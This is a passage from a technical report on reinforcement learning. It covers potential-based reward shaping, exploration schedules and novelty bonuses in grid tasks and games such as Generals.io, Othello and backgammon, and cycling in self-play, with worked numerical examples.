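The shaping must use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm. If a designer gives a reward of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ but trains with $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent in the flag game gets 0.1 for a capture and loses 0.1 one step later. After discounting, it gains 0.001 per loop, or about 0.05 if the loop goes on forever, which is far below 5.03 but not zero. An agent that captures the flag and keeps it retains the full 0.1, so with a potential of 1, keeping the flag would be worth as much as winning.

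Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, made this substitution when they trained agents to move items through a simulated factory. They used a discount factor of 1 for shaping and, in most experiments, 0.95 for the learning algorithms. They acknowledge that this voids the guarantee but judge the practical effect negligible in their case. The factory is a weak test of the mismatch, though, because the potential differences were the agents' entire reward, so there was no separate original reward whose best policy the mismatch could have changed.

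The potential must also be zero when the episode ends. Suppose holding the flag has a potential of 0.5 and there is no discounting. An attacking plan wins 60 per cent of games but gives up the flag, and a defensive plan wins half its games and always keeps the flag. With rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, attacking is worth 0.2 and defending 0. If the flag still counts for 0.5 in the final state, defending is worth 0.5 and the agent learns to defend. Setting the final potential to zero makes the last step deduct the 0.5 gained for holding the flag. Without that deduction, a potential based on material works like a reward for the winning margin.

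A fixed penalty per step shows why this last step matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.01 per step equals the potential-based shaping reward when every state has a potential of 1, since $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. Proper shaping would also deduct 1 on the final step, which would lower the discounted return of every episode by exactly 1, regardless of length. If a designer applies only the 0.01 penalty and omits the final deduction, the agent learns to finish sooner.

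The theorem also lets the potential depend on anything in the state, including the opponent's position, but not on the actions players take in the current step. The bonus for heads breaks this rule, and so would a bonus for guessing where the opponent is about to attack. The potential can use information hidden from the agent, because the sum of the shaping rewards still depends only on the start and end of the episode.

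Some designers change the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential. According to Ritz and colleagues, that work extended the guarantee to changing potentials. The sum still cancels as long as the amount deducted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount credited, before discounting, when it arrived.

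### How shaping steers learning

If shaping doesn't change which policies are best, it must help by changing how the agent finds them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) shows that, in Q-learning with a table of values, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state.

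The corridor from the beginning of the report gives an example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 0.5, and a potential of 0.5 in the middle cell and 0 in the left one. One agent receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at 0. It steps from the left cell to the middle one, gets a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and raises its estimate for that step to 0.225. A second agent gets no shaping reward, but its estimates for the middle cell start at 0.5. After the same step, its target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and its estimate for the step also rises from 0 to 0.225.

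The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax policies depend only on the differences between action values, so both agents choose their next action with the same probabilities. With a table of values, a designer could therefore change the initial estimates instead of shaping the reward.

Initial estimates affect how the agent explores. If they are too high, each action the agent tries returns less than estimated, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Estimates that are too low may lead it to keep using the first strategy that works. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must find a goal, low initial values can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while high values keep the growth polynomial if the environment is deterministic. A badly chosen potential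 can therefore slow learning considerably even if it meets every condition of the theorem.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help the agent. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a 25×25 grid, using each state's true value as its potential.

 

With that potential, the best action in each state has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. If all estimates start at 0, trying the best action doesn't change its estimate, and the agent keeps testing the alternatives. If they start slightly below 0, the best action's estimate rises above the others the first time the agent tries it. The 2025 paper concludes that the agent's ability to use the shaping depends entirely on its initial estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding that how fast epsilon-greedy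 agents learn depends on how optimistic their initial estimates are compared with the potential.

PPO has no table to fill in, but a similar identity holds for the usual way of estimating advantages. That method, generalised advantage estimation, combines the one-step errors $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is a network's estimate of how good a state is. Adding the shaping reward turns each error into

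$$r + \gamma\,\bigl[V(s')+\Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[V(s)+\Phi(s)\bigr].$$

A shaped agent with the estimate $V$ therefore computes the same advantages as an unshaped agent with the estimate $V+\Phi$. Early in training, before the network has learned to predict values, the potential serves as a rough first guess at the value of each state. Once the network predicts values accurately, the effect of shaping on the updates should fade, although the early guidance may already have led the agent to a different style of play.

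Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended Wiewiora's equivalence to several agents that learn at once. They also showed that shaping keeps a game's equilibria the same but, when there are several, can change which one the agents reach, because it changes what they explore and so what all of them experience.

For example, suppose two agents must meet at one of two places. Each gets a reward of 1 if they meet at A, 2 if they meet at B, and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to go to B less than a third of the time, A is the better choice, and both may settle there. A potential that rises as an agent approaches B makes early visits to B more common. Once each agent goes to B more than a third of the time, B is the better choice even without the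 shaping. Devlin and Kudenko report that two earlier applications of potential-based shaping had raised the chance of reaching a better equilibrium in this way.

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so every equilibrium policy does equally well against a perfect opponent, though some win more from weak players. If training reached an equilibrium, shaping therefore could not make the agent harder to exploit. In practice, training often stops well before that, and shaping can then make a large difference.

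### Dense rewards in trained agents

A designer can also use a dense reward that lacks the potential-based form and withdraw it gradually. The agent then maximises

$$r = w\,r_{\text{dense}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{win}},$$

where the weight $w$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. By the end, only winning counts. Until then, the agent trains on a different game. In the flag example, the loop is worth more than an immediate win as long as $5.03\,w > 1-w$, which means until $w$ drops below about 0.17. If the weight falls in a straight line, the loop remains the better choice for the first 83 per cent of the schedule. An agent that has almost stopped exploring by then may never learn to finish the game.

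Rewards for events need not create a profitable loop. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) studies a capture-the-flag game between two simulated boats. The attacker gets 1 point for grabbing the flag and 2 more for bringing it home. If the defender tags it after the grab, the attacker loses 2 points and nets −1, the same as if it had been tagged before the grab. The defender nets 0 from a late tag and 2 from an early one, so it has no reason to let the attacker take the flag first.

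Kliem and Dasgupta added potential-based reward terms for tasks such as staying inside the playing area. Without them, the reward drops from zero to a penalty at the boundary and the training round ends, so an agent must leave the area repeatedly to learn where the edges are. Kliem and Dasgupta report faster learning and higher scores against opponents of two skill levels. They also say shaping can add goals outside the rules of the game, such as saving energy, but exact potential-based shaping can't do this permanently. A lasting preference for saving energy would need a different kind of reward, or training that stopped before the effect of the shaping wore off.

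There is less evidence about what dense rewards contributed in much larger systems. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the team video game Dota 2, reached superhuman play with PPO and no human demonstrations. It used dense, hand-designed rewards and also trained against a pool of its earlier versions, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Its success shows that an agent trained with such rewards can play very well, but not that it needed them.

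Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, made a more controlled comparison in the board game Othello. AlphaZero searches ahead before each move, using a neural network to judge positions, and trains the network on the results of its own games. Boeckx and Neyt built a potential from seven rules of thumb, including the number of legal moves and control of the corners, and used it in two ways. In one, the search adjusted the network's judgement $v$ of each newly reached position:

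$$v' = v + 0.15\,\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{\text{new}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{previous}})\bigr].$$

In the other, the network also had to predict the potential, which was meant to help it learn useful features of a position sooner. The weight of this extra task fell from 1 to 0.1 over 20 training iterations.

They then counted the iterations each agent needed to win 75 per cent of its games against level 30 of Edax, a strong Othello program. They switched the shaping off for these tests. Adjusting the search alone did slightly worse than ordinary AlphaZero. The prediction task alone helped a little, but not always. Only combining the two was consistently faster, and the advantage shrank as the agents searched more positions per move during training.

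The theorem about equilibria doesn't cover the adjusted search. Exact shaping would add a potential difference at every step and lower the value of the final position by its potential, and these terms would cancel except for a constant. Boeckx and Neyt added only the last difference, so the search favoured positions with a high potential. The network still learned to predict the real outcome, but it also learned to imitate the moves the search favoured. This bias may explain why the adjusted search did worse on its own. The shrinking advantage fits the idea that shaping supplies information the agent would otherwise have to find, since a deeper search finds more of it.

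### Generals.io with shaping

The clearest evidence on shaping in a large competitive game comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23×23 cells and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only their own cells and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows both players' total land and total army. A general produces one unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns produces one more. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces units at the same rate as a general. A castle that takes 45 units to capture therefore needs 90 turns to replace them.

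Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate human players, using 16,320 games selected from 347,000 recordings. They then improved it with PPO and self-play for 36 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). The original reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, to which they added potential-based shaping with

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\Phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\Phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\Phi_{\text{castles}}.$$

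Each part is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes the score symmetric, so having twice as much land as the opponent raises the score by the same amount that having half as much lowers it.

Without shaping, the agent soon settled on an aggressive style, spending most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players who defended well could beat it. With shaping, it built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

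Results against a third opponent suggest a smaller improvement in general strength than the direct match does. Against the original imitation of human players, the unshaped agent won 68.8 per cent of games and the shaped agent won 73.6 per cent. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 137 and 178 points, a difference of about 40, while the shaped agent's 71.9 per cent in the direct match corresponds to a lead of about 163. Much of that lead may therefore reflect how well the shaped agent's style works against over-aggressive play in particular. Each figure also comes from a single trained agent of each kind, so chance in training may explain some of the difference.

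An agent that good defenders could beat had not reached an equilibrium, whatever its reward. If the shaping met all the theorem's conditions, it changed the agent's style by helping it move away from a weak strategy sooner, without making aggression less valuable in the long run. But Straka and Schmid don't say whether they set the potential to zero at the end of a game. If they didn't, the agent could gain or lose up to 1 point for its final material, half the gap between a win and a loss, and this changed objective could explain some of its caution.

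The finished agent, which also trained against a small pool of its predecessors, ranked among the top 25 human players. It won 54.8 per cent of 529 games against Human.exe, previously the strongest program, which used hand-written rules.

### Generals.io on wins and losses alone

A year later, Straka and colleagues trained a new agent without human games or reward shaping. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a game that reached the limit of 2,048 turns, with a discount factor of 1. It trained against its current self for seven days on four GPUs. Over a two-month test on the public server, it won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, respectively. It also beat the 2025 agent by 22 games to 1, and a connection failure caused the one loss.

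These results show that an agent can reach superhuman play in Generals.io without intermediate rewards, even though its training games lasted about 730 turns on average. It's unclear whether removing the shaping made the new agent stronger, because that agent also had a different network, a far faster simulator, much more computing time and a final policy averaged over many training steps.

In the full game, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random rarely finds and captures the opponent's general. Straka and colleagues report that training directly on the full game was not effective, so they also made early training easier by starting the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. They then increased the distance in stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. Training moved to the next stage once the agent won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against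 an opponent that moved at random.

Such a curriculum, like shaping, gives an untrained agent something to learn from, but it changes where games start rather than the reward. At short distances, even clumsy play produces wins and losses. Because the final stage is the real game, the curriculum adds no lasting incentive that the designer would have to cancel out. The designer still has to know that shorter distances make winning easier and that the skills carry over to longer ones.

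To measure the effect of shaping separately, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents on 18×18 boards, four with shaping and four without. All eight used the curriculum. The potential compared the players' armies, $a$ and $a'$, and their land, $l$ and $l'$:

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right),$$

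where clip limits each part to between −1 and 1. An agent with 20 per cent more army and 20 per cent more land than its opponent has a potential of about 0.32. The maximum is 0.6, which it reaches with 60 per cent more army and 30 per cent more land, and larger leads earn nothing extra. This version has no term for castles. If both players have 200 units and the agent spends 45 on a castle, the army term drops by about 0.16, so the shaping at first discourages an investment that may pay off later.

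The shaping used the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, and the potential was zero at the end of the game. The shaped and unshaped agents therefore had the same best policies, and any gap between them came from how they learned. The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 training iterations, possibly because the generals are only a few steps apart and collecting land and army distracts from a quick attack. From 2,500 to 6,000 iterations, every shaped agent was ahead of the unshaped agent that started from the same random seed.

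After 24 hours, or about 5,000 iterations, the shaped agents led the unshaped ones by an average of about 150 Elo and won 75 per cent of direct games. After 48 hours, or about 10,000 iterations, the average lead had fallen to about 90 Elo and the win rate to 65 per cent. In two of the four pairs the gap had closed, with differences of +2 and −1 Elo, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219. By then the best unshaped agent was rated above two of the four shaped ones.

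Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage would narrow further with more training, but they did not test this by training a shaped agent at full scale. The superhuman agent trained on roughly 40 billion game turns, about 15 times as many as each agent in the comparison. Two measurements of four pairs are too few to project when the advantage would disappear, although a straight line through the two averages reaches zero before 20,000 iterations. The large gaps that remain in two pairs might close later, or the unshaped agents in those pairs might have settled into a weaker style that more training would not correct. All eight agents used the curriculum, so the experiment also does not show whether shaping could have replaced it.

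## Exploration in environments governed by chance

Potential-based shaping changes how an agent learns without changing which policies are best, but exploration can change both. Some algorithms treat the agent's own random moves as part of the environment, so they train it to avoid states where a random move would be harmful.

### Walking along a cliff

The standard example is the cliff-walking task from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. R Documentation's *Cliff_walking* describes it as a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. There is no discounting. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so the only randomness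 comes from epsilon-greedy exploration with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, which goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. This path takes 13 steps, for a total reward of −13. Another algorithm, SARSA, learns a detour through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 steps along the top row, but it earns more reward than Q-learning during training.

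With four possible moves, exploration produces any particular wrong move with probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$. On the edge path, one such move leads over the cliff in eleven states: a step right from the start, or a step down from any of the ten cells above the cliff. The chance of a fall in one attempt is therefore about

$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 0.24,$$

or roughly one fall in four attempts. The agent falls about 0.32 times for each time it reaches the goal, which costs 32 points. The 13 steps, the steps it repeats after a fall and its harmless random moves bring the total to about −50 per episode. On the detour, the agent is at risk almost only in the start cell, and its total is between −20 and −25.

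The two algorithms differ in one term. SARSA takes its name from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Murphy gives its update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr],$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes next, even if exploration chose it. Q-learning uses the best next action instead. Suppose the agent steps into an edge cell from which the goal is ten steps away. The best action there is worth −10, and stepping down is worth about −113, because the agent loses 100 points and then needs 13 more steps. Q-learning always uses the −10. SARSA uses the −113 one time in 40, which lowers its average target by about 2.6. Over ten edge cells this adds up to about 26 points, far more than the four extra steps of the detour.

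In a six-state example from UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), a SARSA agent that acts greedily 80 per cent of the time likewise learns a longer route that avoids a state where it could lose 100 points.

Which path is better depends on whether the random moves continue after training. If the designer switches exploration off, the Q-learning agent scores −13 and the SARSA agent −17. If the random moves continue, the SARSA agent does better. The agents learn different paths only because the randomness comes from their own exploration. If the environment pushed the agent in a random direction on one step in ten, Q-learning would account for the resulting falls and learn a detour too.

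The detour also becomes less attractive as exploration declines. An agent that falls from the edge loses 100 points and about six steps of progress, so the ten edge cells reduce the expected score by about $10 \times \epsilon/4 \times 106 = 265\,\epsilon$ points per attempt. This equals the loss from the four extra steps along the top row when $\epsilon$ is about 0.015. If $\epsilon$ falls slowly towards zero, SARSA eventually moves to the edge too, and both algorithms learn the same path.

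### How fast exploration may decline

Murphy states that to learn the best policy, a SARSA agent with a table of values must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its policy must become greedy in the limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* credits this result to Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári and adds the same condition on the step size as for Q-learning. Unlike SARSA, Q-learning doesn't need $\epsilon$ to decline.

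A schedule that reduces exploration too quickly fails the first condition. Consider an agent that repeatedly visits a state with two actions. If $\epsilon = 1/n$ on the $n$th visit, exploration selects each action about 7 times in the first million visits, and this number grows very slowly without limit. With $\epsilon = 1/n^2$, exploration selects each action only 0.8 times on average over infinitely many visits. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by 0.99 after every visit, starting from 1, gives each action an average of 50 random trials in total. If $\epsilon$ instead stops falling at 0.05, the agent explores forever but never becomes greedy, and in the cliff example SARSA would keep taking the detour.

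Some designers have the agent explore for a fixed period and then stop. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024) points out that such a policy becomes greedy but doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps updating all its estimates. Less is known about SARSA when $\epsilon$ never declines. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reports that there was no result on how SARSA behaves with a table of values when its policy depends only on the current state, not on time.

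Stopping exploration early is most harmful when rewards are noisy. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so it pays more on average. The agent tries the second arm $n$ times and then always chooses the arm with the higher average so far, staying with the second if they are equal. If the second arm's average ever drops below 0.5 after that, the agent switches to the first arm and never returns, because the first arm's average never changes and the agent collects no new data on the second.

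The chance of getting stuck in this way is 67 per cent with a single trial, 53 per cent with 5 trials and 26 per cent with 25. After 101 trials it is still between 3 and 4 per cent. An agent that overrates an arm corrects the mistake because it keeps choosing that arm. If the second arm gave a reward of exactly 0.6 every time, one trial would be enough.

An agent stuck on the first arm loses 0.1 per step compared with the best choice, and more training of the same kind doesn't help. An agent that keeps $\epsilon$ at 0.1 eventually finds the better arm and then takes the worse one on 5 per cent of steps, losing an average of only 0.005 per step. That small loss makes permanent exploration worthwhile here, but on the cliff a single random move can lose 100 points.

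### Dice that explore for the agent

In some games, chance provides part of the exploration. In backgammon, dice rolls determine how far players can move their pieces. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that reached world-master level by training a neural network on games against itself. TD-Gammon always chose the move its network rated highest, without epsilon-greedy exploration or any other deliberate randomness.

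Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, so there are more than ten trillion possible sequences of ten rolls. Even a network that always plays the move it rates highest therefore encounters a huge variety of positions. A bad roll can also force a move the network rates low, such as leaving a piece exposed, and the rest of the game then provides evidence about that move's value. But chance only partly substitutes for exploration, because the network still plays its highest-rated move whenever a roll leaves a choice. A type of move that it wrongly rates low may therefore get few trials.

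Go has no dice, so two copies of the same network that always chose their best moves would play the same game every time. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* therefore had to add randomness, which it did by sampling moves from a softmax over the values of the positions one move ahead. It gradually lowered the temperature, so that play shifted from nearly random towards always choosing the best predicted move.

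In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) argued that TD-Gammon's success owed more to the game of backgammon and to training against itself than to its learning algorithm. They tested this with a much simpler method, which *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* also describes. They started with a network whose roughly 4,000 parameters were all zero, had it play against a slightly altered copy, and changed its parameters if the copy won. This produced a competitive player without any reinforcement learning.

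The dice are one possible explanation for Pollack and Blair's result. They keep two nearly identical networks from playing the same game repeatedly, and they give the weaker side a chance to recover, so games between unequal players still vary. But dice also make results noisier, since the worse of two networks often wins a short match. The experiment didn't separate these effects from those of self-play, because all the networks played with dice.

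Their player was also much weaker than the one it was meant to match. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro compared his 1992 networks with Pubeval, a common benchmark program, and found that Pollack and Blair's results fell substantially short of his. He suggested that their method had learned only a linear approximation to good play, which adds up features of a position without capturing how they interact. The simple method's success suggests that weak exploration does unusually little harm in backgammon, but Tesauro's comparison suggests that the learning algorithm still mattered.

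### Paying the agent for novelty

If random moves rarely lead to a reward and the environment doesn't supply enough variety, the designer can give the agent a bonus for reaching new states. The simplest exploration bonus depends on a count, for example $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state visited $N$ times. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent has less incentive to return to familiar states.

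Visit counts are of little use when the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Curiosity methods such as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) instead train a second network to predict what will happen next and use its error as the exploration bonus. Random network distillation (RND) uses a network with random, fixed parameters to turn each state into a list of numbers, and trains another network to reproduce these numbers for the states the agent visits. The trained network's error, which is small for familiar states and larger for unfamiliar ones, is the bonus.

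Prediction error is a poor measure of novelty when part of the environment is random. Suppose a fair coin lands on 0 or 1 at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 however many flips the network is trained on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted bonus from watching the coin forever is $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$ times the bonus coefficient. If that coefficient is above 0.04, watching the coin is worth more than an immediate goal reward of 1. Dice and shuffled cards can have the same effect.

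Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an experiment that put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes that result and a case from an agent trained to play Pokémon, where flickering bushes had a similar effect. Count-based bonuses have the same weakness if each random image is a new state. An agent then earns a total bonus of 100 for one hundred steps in front of the screen, compared with about 19 for one hundred visits to a single ordinary state.

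RND is less vulnerable because its network describes the observed state instead of predicting the next one. But rare states still earn large bonuses, and some are rare because they are dangerous. After using up the easy bonuses, RND agents began to seek risks, such as staying close to deadly obstacles. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" calls this behavior "dancing with skulls".

### Taking the bonus back

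Forbes and colleagues repaired such bonuses by turning them into potential-based shaping. The earlier theorems let the potential depend on the state, but a novelty bonus also depends on what the agent has seen before. Forbes and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds as long as the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. Their simplest version pays the bonus $F_t$ as usual on every step except the last of the $N$ steps in an episode. On the last step, it deducts everything it has paid:

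$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

The powers of $\gamma$ increase each deduction to make up for the delay, so the discounted total is exactly zero in every episode. The agent therefore gains no net bonus from watching a noisy screen. A more general version deducts each bonus a fixed number of steps after giving it. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of ten steps, a bonus of 0.1 leads to a deduction of 0.111.

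The bonus can still guide exploration because the agent receives it before the deduction and needs time to learn that the deduction follows. But if the whole deduction comes on the last step, the agent may learn that ending the episode is bad, even when it ends by reaching the goal. To prevent this, Forbes and colleagues also tested versions that first subtract the average bonus, so that the adjusted bonuses and the deductions both average zero.

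The repair was tested on DoorKey, a small maze in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. The bonus was $\alpha/n$ for the $n$th visit to a location within an episode. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by about 0.005, while the second visit to a location earns 0.0125. Waiting therefore increases the agent's total return until the bonus falls to 0.005 on the fifth visit.

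The agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal, but it needed 6.07 million training steps and took an average of 62 steps per episode. With a ten-step delay and the average subtracted, the agent needed 1.19 million training steps and took 38 steps per episode. The agent without a bonus never learned the task, and neither did the agent whose whole bonus was taken back on the last step without the correction for the average, although its reward met the theorem's conditions.

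At $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent never gains by waiting, and the agents finished in 36 or 37 steps under all eight reward schemes. The repair therefore improved the final policy where the plain bonus made delay worthwhile and made little difference otherwise. Each result appears to come from one training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences between the repaired versions may be due to chance.

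Forbes and colleagues returned to the cliff with a reward of 100 for the goal and falls that ended the episode. Q-learning without a bonus found the best path in about 500 episodes. With the RND bonus, it needed about 4,000 to reach similar rewards, and its final path was often too long. Nothing in the grid was random, although Forbes and colleagues call this a textbook case of the noisy-TV problem. A simpler explanation is that they multiplied the bonus by 1,000 and made the prediction network learn very slowly so that the bonus wouldn't fade. Deducting each bonus one step later let the agents consistently find the 13-step path.

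### How bonuses change play

Most studies of exploration bonuses report only scores. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) also recorded where the agents went. They trained PPO agents on five small grid tasks that reward only reaching the goal, with a higher reward for getting there sooner. The bonuses depended on visit counts, the randomness of the policy or ICM's prediction error. They tested each bonus with and without the repair, in ten runs per task.

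On the smaller DoorKey map, agents without a bonus learned the task in eight of ten runs, while agents with a count bonus learned it in every run. On the larger map, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without the repair and six of ten with it. In FourRooms, where the agent searches four connected rooms for a goal, every unrepaired bonus lowered the average score. Agents rewarded for randomness or prediction error spent much of their time searching rooms that didn't contain the goal.

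Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour by measuring the share of time each agent spent in each cell and adding up the absolute differences from an agent trained without a bonus. The total is 0 if both agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never visit the same cells. At 0.5, an agent would have to spend a quarter of its time in different cells to match the one trained without a bonus. The table gives the averages without and with the repair.

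| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Policy randomness | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

The largest value, 0.99, comes from RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Agents rewarded for randomness learned to go to the red door but then seemed to ignore the blue one. The repair lowered the value to 0.55, and the agents learned a nearly optimal policy in seven of ten runs. However, the repair brought behaviour closer to the comparison agent's in only 5 of the 12 cases.

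A large difference from the agents trained without a bonus isn't necessarily a fault. Those agents often took inefficient routes, and some of the agents that differed from them played better. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ somewhat, so part of each measured difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

The theorem behind the repair concerns which policies are best, but these agents were still some way from the best policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give the length of training as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places. Their settings of 1,000 rounds, with 16 copies of the environment and 128 frames each, imply about 2 million. They expect that agents without a bonus would reach the best policy with longer training, and that agents with a count bonus probably would too, because that bonus shrinks as the counts rise.

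## Why exploration changes the outcome of self-play

In self-play, exploration can determine whether training settles at all, whereas in the cliff example it only changed which path the agent settled on. Two agents that learn only from reward may keep cycling through strategies as each adapts to the other. A lasting incentive to play randomly can stop the cycling, but it also moves the point where they settle away from the Nash equilibrium.

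### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against its current policy, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A simplified policy gradient method multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the action's average reward against the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

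If the agent starts by playing rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, paper earns 0.1 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. Training therefore makes paper more common and scissors rarer. Once paper is more common than rock, scissors earns a positive average reward and becomes more common. When scissors is common, rock does well again, and the cycle repeats.

The product of the three probabilities shows whether the agent is getting closer to equilibrium. It is 1/27, or about 0.037, for uniform play and smaller for any other policy. One step of training changes it to

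$$\text{new product} = \frac{\text{old product}}{Z^3}, \qquad Z = \sum_i x_i\,e^{\eta r_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the probability of action $i$. The rewards $r_i$ drop out because they always add up to zero. The agent's average reward against itself is also zero, and because the exponential function curves upwards, $Z$ is greater than 1 unless all three actions earn the same. The product therefore falls with every step, and the agent spirals outwards. With $\eta = 1$, the first step lowers it from 0.0360 to 0.0357.

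Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Near the equilibrium, a full loop takes about 109 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and leaves the agent about 20 per cent further from uniform play. With $\eta = 0.01$, a loop takes about 1,090 steps and leaves the agent about 2 per cent further out. The agent would circle at a constant distance only if the steps were infinitely small.

These cycles also occur in games other than rock-paper-scissors. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, studied a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader, which add up each action's past values and favour the actions with the highest totals. Earlier work had shown that in zero-sum matrix games, where each player moves once, players using these rules keep returning close to their starting strategies if the equilibrium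 uses every action. Perolat and colleagues extended the proof to games with several moves and hidden information.

The average of all the policies produced during training does approach an equilibrium, and many poker programs rely on this. It is less useful with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their policies. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes two workarounds. A designer can store many copies of the network and pick one at random for each game, which takes a lot of computing resources in large games. The designer can also train another network to imitate the average, but this adds further errors.

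### An entropy bonus that was not enough

An entropy bonus should pull the policy back towards uniform play. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) tested this in rock-paper-scissors with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that learns from sampled games, and no neural network. The bonus coefficient was either 0.0003, typical of single-agent training, or 0.2, typical of training with several agents. The players started either with uniform play or with both always choosing rock, and each setting had ten random seeds.

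When the players started from uniform play, they moved away from the equilibrium with either bonus, though more slowly with the larger one. They would not have moved if they had learned from exact average rewards, since every action earns 0 on average against uniform play. But rewards from sampled games vary by chance. If paper happens to win more often than expected, the agent plays more paper, which starts the cycle.

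Players that started from rock with the small bonus stayed with rock, because a policy gradient has little chance to relearn actions that the policy rarely takes. If both players choose paper once in 1,000 games and scissors equally rarely, the reward raises paper's logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) by an average of about 0.001 times the step size. A bonus of 0.2 adds another 0.0014 times the step size, but a bonus of 0.0003 adds only 0.000002 times the step size.

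### The quantal response equilibrium

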